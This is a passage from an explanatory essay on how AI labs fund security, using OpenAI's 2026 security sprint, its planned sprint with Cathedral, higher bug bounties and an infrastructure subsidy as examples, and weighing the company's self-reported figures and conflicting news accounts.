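With $30 million, the hypothetical lab could pay for the basic package and split the remaining $10 million equally between design work and tests. With $80 million, it could buy both the basic and advanced packages, but it would have no money left to test whether they worked. I would rather the lab trimmed the advanced package a little than skipped the tests, because its estimates of what each package achieves are also guesses.

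### OpenAI's sprints

OpenAI's security sprint in 2026 followed the first part of this order. Its staff and models looked for and repaired software flaws across more than 100 service areas. OpenAI says it closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before it had finished listing its systems or working out who was responsible for each one. Starting early was sensible, since a team doesn't need a complete inventory to fix a serious flaw it knows about.

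Much of OpenAI's work was sorting the findings. It identified 37% of them as duplicates. Its models reproduced 19.5% of the findings when they tried the reported flaws on running software. The rest weren't all false alarms, because some tests couldn't run properly until staff had supplied missing components. OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this testing. Its coding agent, Codex, wrote all the repairs, and the company later reversed 0.53% of them.

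These are OpenAI's own figures, from a page that encourages other companies to use its security tools. The page gives percentages without the total number of findings, and a low reversal rate shows that the repairs rarely broke anything but doesn't show that they stopped an attacker. OpenAI also acknowledges that some repairs its staff had approved had not yet reached all the machines that needed them, so a lab that counts approved repairs would overestimate its security.

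The number of engineers OpenAI moved is less clear. The claim that it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers comes from one unnamed person in a Reuters story that The Indian Express carried. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says instead that the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* calls them product engineers.

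Reassigning people could provide much more work than borrowing some of their time. If a company has 1,000 engineers, reassigning a quarter of them full time for three months provides about 62 person-years of work, while borrowing the same people for one day a week over that period provides about 12. That quarter of the engineers may also overlap with the 250 people in the sprint, who came from security, research and product teams, so adding the two groups together could count some people twice.

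On 2 November, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, this time with Cathedral, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic's business systems the month before. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. The announcement came after Reuters had asked OpenAI to comment on employees' complaints about security, so the coming story may have influenced the timing. Even so, a test by people who recently broke into a competitor is more demanding than OpenAI checking its own work.

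OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, more than quadrupling them according to India TV News. The company pays only when somebody finds a flaw, and the rewards attract people with skills its own staff may lack. There was room for an increase, since Hacktron received $6,500 for getting into the internal code repository.

The same announcement included $1 billion of subsidised AI access over six months for organisations that protect critical digital infrastructure. The subsidy mostly reduces losses outside the company, which the invented lab had little reason to count. It should also bring customers to OpenAI, and subsidising access to its own product costs OpenAI less than giving away the same amount in cash.

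Both sprints concentrate on flaws in software and settings, so they are a good way to spend the first part of a budget and can show results within days. They would do much less to stop an engineer from selling a training recipe she is allowed to read. A secure facility needs years of steady funding, which a few weeks of everyone's attention can't replace. A lab that funds security mainly in response to emergencies will probably keep postponing work on insider threats and secure facilities.
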